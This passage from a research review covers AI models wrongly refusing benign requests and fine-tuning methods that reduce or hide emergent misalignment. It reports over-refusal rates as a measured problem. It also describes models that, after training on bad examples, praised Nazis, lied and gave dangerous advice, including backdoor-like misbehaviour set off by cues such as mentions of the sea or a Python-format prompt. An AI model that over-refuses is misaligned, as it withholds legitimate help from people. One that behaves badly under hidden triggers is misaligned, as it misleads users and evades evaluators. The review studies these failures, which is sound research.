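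The surface-word explanation also fits some languages better than others. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests to rewrite hate speech in harmless language, which models often refuse because of the hate speech itself. In Spanish, more than 30 per cent of the texts that Qwen2.5 7B wrongly refused to rewrite contained swear words. In French, the share was between 4 and 8 per cent across the models, and it was similarly low in German, Korean and Chinese. Training on harmless Spanish examples with swear words might therefore reduce wrong refusals in Spanish, but the other languages would need examples that correct a misreading of the request.

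Models seem to rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) measured refusals by four commercial models in nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest overall rate, at 0.44 per cent. It refused 1.5 per cent of questions in Swahili and 2.0 per cent in Zulu, but none in English, German or Spanish. Gemini 3 Flash refused none in any language. The benchmark's questions were not designed to look harmful, so these low rates are little evidence of how often models refuse borderline questions, such as those about lethal doses.

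The results are very different in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set repeats the same task with a human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and one from a toxin or an organism under stricter controls. In May 2026, 19 models received all 141 prompts, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

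A gap that large need not come from training data. Of the refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8 per cent cited safety policy in a few standard forms. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came more from the company's access system than from the models' weights. In a smaller test with 36 prompts, they also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Refusal rates then varied by 27 to 87 points for the three models from other companies, with no change to the weights, and by at most 7 points for Anthropic's two models.

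None of these studies of languages, medicine and biology varied the harmless training data. They show where wrong refusals occur, but not whether training on more borderline examples in Japanese or protein design would remove them.

### Missing data or a chosen trade-off

Models may over-refuse because developers gave them too few harmless examples near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. A rival explanation is that any such boundary produces some wrong refusals and some harmful answers, and developers deliberately accept more wrong refusals in order to get fewer harmful answers. OR-Bench gives the rival explanation some support, because safer models among the 32 it tested tended to refuse more harmless prompts, according to Weidener and colleagues' summary.

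Missing data doesn't fully explain wrong refusals, because adding it can also make attacks more successful. This effect was small with WildJailbreak, where wrong refusals fell by 52 points and successful jailbreaks rose by 1.5 points. But Lu and colleagues found that larger amounts of borderline data sharply increased the success of attacks, and Xue and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff as their harmless prompts more closely resembled the harmful ones.

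The political pairs show how the choice depends on what each error costs. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, r the rate of wrong refusals, a the rate at which the model answers harmful requests, and C_r and C_a the costs of the two errors. The expected cost per request is

(1 − h) · r · C_r + h · a · C_a

In López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment, the harmless data lowered the rate of wrong refusals (r) by 28.8 points and raised the rate of harmful requests answered (a) by 4.2 points. This counts every harmful request that the model did not refuse as answered. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, the harmless data is worth adding as long as a harmful answer is less than about seven times as bad as a wrong refusal. If only 1 per cent of requests are harmful, it is worth adding as long as a harmful answer is less than almost 700 times as bad.

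A developer building a civics tutor would probably accept that exchange, but one worried about help with a pandemic weapon might not. No dataset can show which developer is right, and López-Ávila and colleagues call the boundary between persuasion and legitimate political information a normative choice.

But many wrong refusals don't make a model safer. Weidener and colleagues measured how well each model told risky biology prompts from benign ones with Youden's J, the rate of correct refusals minus the rate of wrong ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the risky prompts. If it had been made stricter on purpose, it should at least have caught more of them.

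## What does the KL penalty in reinforcement learning protect?

The KL penalty keeps a model close to its old behaviour on the prompts used for training, but doesn't guarantee that its behaviour on other prompts will stay the same. Developers choose the training prompts mainly for what the model should learn rather than what it should preserve.

### One average over the training prompts

For a single prompt x, the divergence between the current model π and the reference model π_ref is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the responses y that π generates. The whole objective is therefore one average:

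maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL penalty is averaged over prompts from the training set and the current model's responses to them. Each prompt x includes the system prompt, so the same question with a different system prompt counts as a different prompt.

Even on the training prompts, the penalty allows large changes. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, use a known formula for the model that maximises this objective:

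π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In their experiments, a correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one received 0. With β at 0.05, one of their settings, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A model that solved a problem 20 per cent of the time would move to almost 100 per cent, because this adds 0.8 to the average reward and the KL penalty is only 0.05 · ln 5 = 0.08. The optimal model still preserves the relative probabilities of answers with equal rewards. If the reference model gave one correct answer twice as often as another, the optimal model does too.

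### Weight changes that cost little

For a small change u to the model's weights, the average divergence on the training prompts is approximately

½ uᵀFu = ½ · average of (u · g)²

where g is the gradient of a response's log-probability, and the average covers the training prompts and the reference model's responses to them. The matrix F, called the Fisher information, summarises how strongly those responses react to a weight change in each direction. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, use the approximation to show the limits of a KL penalty: the weights can move a long way at little cost in any direction to which F gives little weight.

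Suppose a model has two weights, A and B, that affect its responses independently. On the training prompts, the average squared gradient is 4 for A and 0.04 for B. Changing A by 0.1 produces a divergence of about ½ · 4 · 0.1² = 0.02 on those prompts, and changing B by 1, ten times as much, produces the same divergence. If the average squared gradient for B is 4 on prompts in another language, the same change in B produces a divergence of about 2 there, a hundred times as large. The approximation is less reliable for a change this large, but the penalty would not reflect the damage because it includes no prompts in that language.

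The reward also comes from the training prompts, so plain gradient descent would make only small changes to weights that those prompts barely use. But people usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients can move about as far as weights with large ones.

*CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general bound. The paper calls preservation data "anchors" and defines a transfer coefficient κ for each ability the trainer hopes to keep. For any change to the weights, the ability's sensitivity can be divided by the anchors' sensitivity, and κ is the largest value of this ratio over the directions in which training moves the weights. If the penalised divergence on the anchors is ε, the divergence on the ability's own inputs is at most about κ · ε. In the example with two weights, κ is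 100 if training can move B. In general, κ is infinite if training moves the weights in a direction that affects the ability but not the anchors.

All of this holds only for small changes to the weights. Kumar and colleagues estimated how far the weights could move before the quadratic formula became unreliable, and found that real training passed that distance within about 120 steps. The penalty doesn't depend on the formula, because trainers compute the divergence from the two models' actual outputs.

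### What a small divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence into a limit on behaviour. For any yes-or-no property of a response, such as whether it is a refusal, the rate under the new model differs from the rate under the reference model by at most

√(KL / 2)

With an average KL of 0.02, the refusal rate on the training prompts can change by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the reference model refused half of these prompts, the new model refuses between 40 and 60 per cent of them.

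For rare behaviour, the exact limit is tighter than Pinsker's, but it can still permit a large relative change. A divergence of 0.02 allows a behaviour to rise from 1 per cent of responses to about 3.5 per cent. The average can also hide large changes on a few prompts. If ten prompts out of a thousand each have a divergence of 2 and the rest have none, the average is 0.02, but Pinsker's inequality puts no limit on the change in those ten.

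The inequality also applies to the divergence over whole responses, but training logs often record divergence per token. Per-token divergences add up, so 0.02 per token amounts to 2 over a 100-token response. Even a small divergence limits behaviour only on prompts like those used to measure it.

### Training with a safety prompt and testing without it

Latif and colleagues tried to improve the safety of VibeThinker-3B, an open reasoning model with three billion parameters. During training, they used a system prompt instructing the model to refuse harmful requests and help with safe ones. Without it, the model might never have refused the hardest requests, leaving no safe responses to reward. They tested the model without the system prompt because people who download an open model may not use one.

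They compared three forms of training:

- GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. They used it with a KL penalty, with β at 0.04.
- Evolution strategies add random noise to the weights of 30 copies of the model, score each copy, and move the original towards the noise that scored well.
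- ESPG is the same procedure with an anchor on the weights. At each step, it pulls every weight back towards its starting value by 0.5 per cent of the distance it has moved.

The safety test had 200 harmful prompts, with eight responses to each. The other test had 200 mathematics problems.

| Training | Unsafe responses (%) | Mathematics problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 93.0 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 15.3 | 88.0 |
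| Evolution strategies, no anchor | 13.8 | 91.5 |
| Evolution strategies, with anchor (ESPG) | 9.9 | 92.5 |

GRPO had no detectable effect on safety when tested without the system prompt. With the system prompt, its average reward had risen from 0.845 after 50 steps to 0.906 after 150, the version used in the test. This improvement apparently did not carry over to conversations without the system prompt, but the two evaluations also used different requests and sampling settings, which may explain part of the difference.

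The KL divergence logged during GRPO training was less than about 0.0019 per token, but responses averaged roughly 750 tokens, so the divergence of a whole response could be as high as 1.4. Pinsker's inequality would then allow the unsafe rate to change by up to 84 percentage points, even on the training prompts. The logged figure is also only a rough estimate, because the responses were sampled with a procedure that favours likely tokens. As Latif and colleagues point out, a divergence measured with the system prompt does not limit how much the unsafe rate can change without that prompt.

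The experiment does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because Latif and colleagues did not report GRPO without the penalty or evolution strategies with it. The table therefore doesn't show that an anchor on the weights works and a KL penalty doesn't. The two methods also update the weights in entirely different ways and used different amounts of data. GRPO trained on 1,000 prompts and 19,200 responses, and evolution strategies trained on 30 prompts and 90,000 responses. The two versions of evolution strategies are better matched, since they differed only in the anchor. The anchor lowered the unsafe rate by 3.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 6.1. But this result comes from one training run per method, and the same Claude model graded the responses in training and in the test.

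The training was meant to improve safety, so the unsafe rate mainly measures how well the new behaviour spread to another context. Mathematics is the better test of preservation because none of the methods rewarded it. The GRPO model solved ten fewer problems than the original model despite the KL penalty. This drop falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.052), and it may not be a loss of mathematical skill. The GRPO model failed 16 problems that the original model solved, but on 14 of them it gave no final answer.

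Latif and colleagues also tried GRPO with fewer prompts. The unsafe rate was 21.3 per cent with 30 prompts, 19.5 with 100 and 17.4 with 500, all higher than before training. A wider set of prompts may have protected the model better, which would fit the theory. But the same prompts also taught the new behaviour, and the records don't show whether the runs differed in other ways.

### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

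In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by people, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the training prompts for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Despite the penalty, the model's scores on several public tests fell, a loss they called an alignment tax.

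They repaired much of it by adding a term to the objective:

γ · average of ln π(text), over passages from the pretraining data

This is the ordinary language-modelling objective. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every response in reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, which received a few worked examples before each question. Both reinforcement learning columns include the KL penalty.

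| Test | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | Reinforcement learning | With pretraining text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing an ending | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining text. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they removed that text and raised the penalty coefficient β step by step, using the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Even at a β of 2.0, a hundred times the default, the scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. With the pretraining text included, setting its coefficient γ to 20 or more recovered both scores with a much smaller drop in reward.

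The training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers, help explain why. More than 96 per cent of the training data was in English. In a related set of customer prompts, 45.6 per cent asked the model to generate text and only 2.6 per cent asked questions about a supplied passage. The penalty was therefore computed on little reading comprehension and probably even less translation from French. Raising β strengthens the penalty on changes that show up on these prompts, but it doesn't penalize changes that show up only on other kinds of text.

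The comparison changes the loss as well as the text, since the pretraining term rewards good predictions while the KL penalty rewards keeping the model's predictions unchanged. A KL penalty on pretraining text would have separated the effects of these two changes. In Marek and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning, such a penalty worked far better than the ordinary training loss, which suggests that the penalty is not the problem and that the choice of text matters a great deal.

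Adding pretraining text to reinforcement learning did not restore all of the lost performance. On DROP, without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model trained on demonstrations scored 15.8, and the final model scored 15.2, so most of the loss came before reinforcement learning began. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smaller model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuAD also fell slightly below GPT-3's, even with the pretraining term.

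### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

The KL penalty may protect little outside the training prompts, but reinforcement learning can preserve a model's other skills without it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which they ran without a KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. When both methods reached the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

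One explanation for the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is how far each method moves the model on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards answers from an outside source, even if the model was very unlikely to produce them. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning it trains on the model's own current responses, so it mostly makes some of the answers the model already gave more frequent.

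Suppose a model must output an even digit, and it outputs 4 with probability 0.6, 8 with probability 0.1, and odd digits otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers gives 4 a probability of 6/7 and 8 a probability of 1/7. The KL divergence from the original model is then ln(1/0.7) = 0.36. A supervised dataset that always answers 8 is just as correct, but matching it takes a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1 and under suitable conditions, on-policy training ends at the model that solves the task with the smallest divergence from the original.

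They tested the link with forgetting by training a small image network that already recognised clothing to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any digit of the right kind as a correct answer. The divergence from the original network on the digits explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In the language models, the divergence on the new task explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight change was a much weaker predictor, explaining 34 to 58 per cent in the small network, depending on how they measured it.

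Two further tests suggest that the final distribution of answers matters more than the algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on correct labels chosen to minimize divergence, the small network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In the other test, a model trained on answers from a model that had already undergone reinforcement learning matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting.

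This result is compatible with the Fisher argument that a small divergence on one set of prompts guarantees nothing about another, because that argument concerns the worst case and Shenfeld and colleagues measured what usually happened. Training doesn't select for the weight changes that do the most harm elsewhere, so a run that changes the model less on the new task will tend to change it less on other tasks too. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain the mechanism. Their forgetting score for language models combines a handful of benchmarks, so it could miss the collapse of a single ability.

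Chen and colleagues tested the penalty by training Llama and Qwen models with GRPO, with β at 0.05 and at 0, and measuring how much performance fell on tasks outside the training set, including two safety tests. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar with and without the penalty, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues too attribute the low rate of forgetting to on-policy data. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model still caused considerable forgetting, but collecting new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch reduced it substantially. Much of reinforcement learning's protection against forgetting therefore comes from how it gathers data rather than from the KL penalty.

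### Collapses that the average hides

Kumar and colleagues challenged this reassuring view in November 2026. They used reinforcement learning to train models that process both images and text, teaching each one a single new skill, such as navigation, answering medical questions or solving puzzles. They then measured the largest loss on any of ten other benchmarks as well as the average change. In the most severe case, a Qwen3-VL model learned to answer medical questions almost perfectly but lost 67 per cent of its score on counting objects in pictures. The average hid such losses because scores on science and reasoning rose in the same runs. The damaged model still wrote fluent explanations, but they no longer matched the picture.

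The table shows the largest percentage loss on any benchmark after training on the medical questions. The KL penalty was applied to the training prompts. The last column shows Kumar and colleagues' own method, content-free anchoring (CFA), which penalises changes in the model's predictions on sequences of random tokens.

| Model | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO with KL penalty | CFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67.4 | 36.0 | 0.3 |
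| InternVL3.5-1B | 56.6 | 25.6 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 13.4 | 52.7 | 3.6 |

The penalty roughly halved the worst loss on two models, but on Gemma the worst loss was almost four times as large with the penalty as without it. These are single runs, and for InternVL and Gemma the comparison includes methods that may have learned the medical task less well. The results therefore can't show that the penalty caused the damage on Gemma, but they do show that a severe loss can occur even with it. The penalty worked better on the largest Qwen model (eight billion parameters), where the worst loss was between 7.6 and 14.2 per cent across the three skills.

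The conflict with the 2025 results is smaller than it looks. Shenfeld's and Chen's teams trained mostly text-only language models, and Kumar's team also found much less forgetting in four such models. The new skills that Kumar's team taught may also have been less familiar to the models from pretraining. And a finding that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting on average doesn't rule out the collapse of one ability.

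### Random text as preservation data

CFA works even though its preservation data is meaningless. Before training, a frozen copy of the model runs once over 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens each. At every position, it records the average embedding of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Training then penalises the current model for departing from these recorded averages. This penalty replaces the KL divergence, which treats a switch to a synonym like any other change of token.

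Kumar and colleagues tested whether content matters by applying the same penalty to real examples chosen to cover five kinds of ability. With 320 examples, the real ones protected the model better than random sequences did. The random sequences caught up at 640 and then did better on the worst-hit benchmark. For the smallest Qwen model trained on navigation, the worst loss with 1,280 examples was 14.1 per cent using real examples and 3.5 per cent using random sequences. The real examples were shorter, but the random sequences kept their advantage when the number of tokens was equal.

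The transfer coefficient offers an explanation. Anchors need to react to the weight changes from training, which they can do without resembling the abilities at risk. Random tokens seem to exercise a wide range of directions in the model, while real examples exercise those that their subjects use. On six additional benchmarks, the real examples preserved the model's ability to read text in images but not its ability to understand diagrams, and they covered only the first of these abilities.

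Kumar and colleagues prove that random text can prevent incidental drift, but that protecting abilities close to the new task requires examples with relevant content. This limit matters for safety training because much of the damage from refusal training and unlearning is close to the target, though they did not test either method.

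## Can harmless data mixed into fine-tuning hide damage instead of preventing it?

Harmless data mixed into fine-tuning can both prevent damage and hide it. Mixing it with bad training examples often makes a model behave much better on the usual tests, but the model may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad examples.

This section concerns damage to a model's general conduct. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice has the same effect.

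This question matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer's data may be bad by accident or on purpose. One remedy is to mix in ordinary requests with good answers. These examples are preservation data, since they train the model to keep behaving well while the customer's data changes it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, gave early evidence that harmless data can reduce misalignment. They varied the share of bad examples in training sets of 6,000. GPT-4o became misaligned when a quarter of the health advice in its training set was subtly wrong, but insecure code had only a mild effect even when it made up three quarters of the set. They also trained a model that insecure code had already misaligned on good examples, for 35 steps in batches of four. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent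 with secure code and 0.5 per cent with correct health advice.

Two of their other results suggested that the repair was incomplete. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. And when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, an internal feature linked to toxic characters became more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. The speed of the repair is also in doubt, because Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that rapid recovery of this kind largely disappeared when they controlled for response length.

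### Five safeguards compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for a safeguard that would stop bad behaviour from spreading without stopping the model from learning the customer's task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of bad legal, medical or security advice, and compared five safeguards:

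- a KL penalty computed on the fine-tuning data
- LDIFS, which penalises the squared distance between the model's activations and those of the original model
- persona steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way
- inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt during training that describes the model as evil, for a similar reason
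- interleaving, which spreads harmless examples evenly through the fine-tuning data

The main test had eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, each asked in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. It counted as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. The table gives percentages for the models trained on bad medical advice. Interleaving added 5 per cent of harmless data, or 270 examples.

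| Safeguard | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75 | 11.21 | 51.73 |
| KL penalty | 1.58 | 0.54 | 35.77 |
| LDIFS | 20.21 | 11.08 | 51.27 |
| Persona steering | 0.17 | 1.88 | 29.67 |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.75 | 4.75 | 52.47 |
| Random harmless data | 4.42 | 13.33 | 52.00 |
| Selected harmless data | 3.38 | 14.63 | 53.52 |
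| Selected, refusals removed | 1.48 | 10.62 | 52.35 |

The last column measures how well the model learned the customer's task, so a high number there means the safeguard did not interfere. Persona steering was best on general questions but weakened the medical task. In a separate test with reinforcement learning on school mathematics, persona steering cut accuracy from 90.7 to 38.3 per cent. Selected harmless data with the refusals removed did well on both general questions and the customer's task for all four datasets, although each figure comes from a single run.

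### Choosing examples that a misaligned model predicts badly

Kaczér and colleagues took their harmless examples from WildGuardMix, a public set of requests and answers. To select the most useful ones, they trained several models to be misaligned, none of them on the customer's dataset, and gave every harmless example the score

s = (average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + ε)

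The loss is averaged over the answer's tokens only. If ε is negligible, an answer with a loss of 0.5 under the aligned model and 1.0 under the misaligned ones scores 1. An answer with losses of 2.0 and 2.5 has the same gap but scores only 0.25. The score therefore favours answers with a low loss under the aligned model and a much higher loss under the misaligned ones. The constant ε keeps short answers with unusually low losses from dominating the ranking.

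Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests. Training on so many refusals made answers to general questions less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore dropped any answer with a word such as "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" in its first ten words.

Removing refusals from the selected data greatly reduced misalignment. With the refusals left in, selected data did worse than random data for security advice (2.85 per cent misaligned, against 1.38) and no better for legal advice (2.41 against 2.33). Without them, the rates for selected data fell to 1.26 and 0.79 per cent respectively. Kaczér and colleagues did not test random data with the refusals removed, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from the selection score.

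Selection helped more clearly with coherence. When the share of harmless data rose from 5 to 50 per cent, random data cut medical misalignment to 0.52 per cent but raised incoherence to 29.57 per cent. The selected and filtered data reached 0.08 per cent misalignment with 12.07 per cent incoherence. Random prompts answered by the original model also kept incoherence fairly low, at 14.54 per cent. Most of the added incoherence therefore came from the answers in WildGuardMix rather than from the harmless prompts.

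On a model with 32 billion parameters, mixing in 5 per cent selected data no longer worked better than mixing in random data for legal or security advice. At 50 per cent, selected data worked better for all four datasets.

### A KL penalty that blocked new arithmetic

The KL penalty also did well on general questions, but it could prevent a model from learning a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with algebra in which the usual signs had new meanings. In the simplest version, plus and times were swapped, so 4 + 2 equalled 8. The model solved 30 per cent of these problems after ordinary fine-tuning, but none after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. In two harder versions, it solved at most 1 per cent with the penalty, compared with 34 and 38 per cent without it.

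The penalty was computed on the same examples that taught the new meanings. The original model gives 8 a very low probability as the answer to 4 + 2, so learning the task requires the change that the penalty discourages. The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning creates the same conflict.

The problem doesn't affect every new task. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6 per cent with the penalty and 41.6 per cent without it. Kaczér and colleagues did not try a KL penalty on separate harmless text, which had worked well for Marek and colleagues.

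### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) added cues from the bad training data to the usual questions and found misbehaviour in models that had seemed well behaved without them. The paper calls this conditional misalignment.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes. Every recipe for fish or seafood contained something dangerous, such as oleander leaves, and all the others were safe. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions and kept its score on a test of truthfulness. But it gave some misaligned answers when the questions mentioned the sea, 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3 per cent when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The problem was less well hidden in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned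 answers to ordinary questions even when only 10 per cent of the recipes were poisoned.

A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues then added a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. The questions were still about topics such as boredom and gender roles, but the model trained on 90 per cent insecure code now gave misaligned answers 25.0 per cent of the time. Raising the share of harmless chat from 10 to 80 per cent reduced this only to 22.3 per cent.

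GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3.1 also showed it when trained on a mix of chat and bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

In a third experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 harmless chats. After all 10,000, the share of misaligned answers was close to zero on the usual questions and 0.41 per cent with the Python prompt, or about ten answers out of 2,400, all on two of the eight questions. The original model gave none, so the later training did not fully repair the damage, but it left far less conditional misbehaviour than mixing did. One likely reason is that a mix keeps reinforcing the bad behaviour until training ends, while later training on chat does not.

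### Learning when to behave well

Harmless data teaches a model to behave well on the kind of prompt it contains. If none of the harmless prompts look like the bad ones, a model can fit all the training data by behaving badly in one context and well everywhere else.

The three-weight model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave on a prompt is the sum of the weights that apply to that prompt, and all weights start at zero. One weight applies to every prompt, one to prompts that mention a medical situation, and one to requests for medical advice. All three apply to a request for medical advice, so to learn the bad advice, the model needs them to add up to 1. The smallest change that achieves this raises each weight to ⅓.

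Mixing ordinary harmless requests into fine-tuning forces the first weight back to zero, and the other two rise to ½. The model then no longer tends to misbehave on ordinary questions, but it still does when those questions follow a medical remark. That tendency disappears only if the harmless data also includes ordinary questions that follow medical remarks.

| Training data | Ordinary question | Ordinary question after a medical remark | Request for medical advice |
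|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
| With ordinary harmless requests | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| With harmless requests after medical remarks as well | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this example, ordinary harmless data lowers misbehaviour in both contexts, but much more in the one that tests usually cover.

Conditional misalignment can also arise without mixing. Betley and colleagues originally trained GPT-4o on insecure code with no harmless data, and adding a coding context to the questions raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20 to 65 per cent. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) attached a fixed instruction about answer format to every piece of bad medical advice in the training data. Three models trained only on this data gave misaligned answers 12.2 to 22.8 per cent of the time with the instruction and at most 1 per cent without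 it. Adding an equal share of harmless medical data hardly changed these figures.

The models in Saxena's experiment already behaved well because of their earlier training, so they may not have needed harmless examples to learn the contrast. The instruction was also an unusually clear signal because it appeared in every bad example. Ordinary bad advice has no such label, and without harmless data its effects spread widely enough for standard questions to detect them.

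### Would the original questions have caught it?

Kaczér and colleagues' 24 questions would probably have missed most of this conditional misbehaviour, because none resembled a conversation about medicine, law or computer security. Some had the model fill in a template, which is a little like a coding task, but fine-tuning on insecure code had barely misaligned their 7-billion-parameter model in the first place.

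Two members of the team, Mai and Kaczér, later tested this directly in *ContextLift* (2026). They fine-tuned the same model on the same kinds of bad advice and added 20 per cent random harmless data with the refusals removed. They asked the 24 questions, then repeated the eight basic ones with a single sentence about the user's situation before each. For example, the user might mention changing passwords to the security model before asking how to make a quick buck. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned, averaged over three runs. The last row shows the results of a remedy that puts harmless requests in the same context as the bad ones.

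| Harmless data | Security, usual questions | Security, with cue | Legal, usual questions | Legal, with cue | Medical, usual questions | Medical, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 63.4 | 37.7 | 69.5 | 34.4 | 75.3 |
| Random | 1.9 | 18.9 | 2.9 | 41.9 | 5.6 | 58.2 |
| Random, half with added context | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

With random harmless data mixed into its fine-tuning, the medical model looked fairly safe on the usual questions, but more than half of its answers were misaligned when the prompt included one medical sentence. A sentence about an everyday topic raised the rate only to 11.7 per cent, so the medical content mattered. Some of the prompts with a medical sentence could be read as requests for medical advice, which the model had learned to answer badly, but the rate was still 52.4 per cent on prompts that could not be read that way.

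We can't tell from these figures whether the data selected by Kaczér and colleagues would leave the same gap, because Mai and Kaczér used random data to get them. The selection score depends on how well different models predict an answer, not on whether the prompt resembles the customer's data. Selected data could therefore have the same weakness, but neither team tested it with cues.

### Harmless answers in the harmful context

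If the model has learned to link a context with bad behaviour, the natural remedy is to show it good behaviour in that context. Mai and Kaczér's method, ContextLift, does this without identifying the bad examples or even the subject:

1. Take the opening sentences of random prompts in the customer's data, stopping before the first request.
2. Copy half of the harmless examples and attach one of these openings to each copy.
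3. Keep the original good answers, and use the copies in place of the other half of the harmless data.

In one copy, a user complains about security alerts on a laptop and then asks for a Disney character's Instagram account. The answer is the same as it was without the complaint.

The method lowered misaligned answers after a medical cue from 58.2 to 12.8 per cent, with the same amount of data. Copies without the added opening did not help (59.1 per cent), so the reduction came from the added context. Openings from everyday conversations lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent. The examples with openings may have taught the model to respond to the request instead of the remark before it, whatever the remark was about.

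The models still gave bad advice when asked for it, as they had learned to do, and scores on four harmless tasks fell by at most 1.3 points. However, the method can cover only contexts that appear in the customer's prompts. Mai and Kaczér also tested only one model, with cues from the same fields as the openings.

Good answers also seem to work better when they concern the same subject as the bad ones. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on equal parts of bad medical advice and harmless chat. On standard questions, 28.5 per cent of its coherent answers were misaligned. Deleting half of the bad advice lowered this only to 26.3 per cent, while replacing the same half with correct answers lowered it to 14.1 per cent.

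Epifano also took models that were already misaligned and trained them a little further. Training on corrected medical answers reduced misalignment by 12.5 points more than training on the same amount of general chat. Correct answers to different medical questions worked about as well as corrections of the original bad answers, so a developer may not need to find every bad example.

The 28.5 per cent figure also shows that general harmless data doesn't always make a model pass even the standard tests. Kaczér and colleagues had reduced misalignment to 4.42 per cent with far less harmless data. Epifano used a larger model, different chat data and a much more restricted form of fine-tuning that changed only one layer. Any of these could explain the difference.

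### How much the mixing is worth

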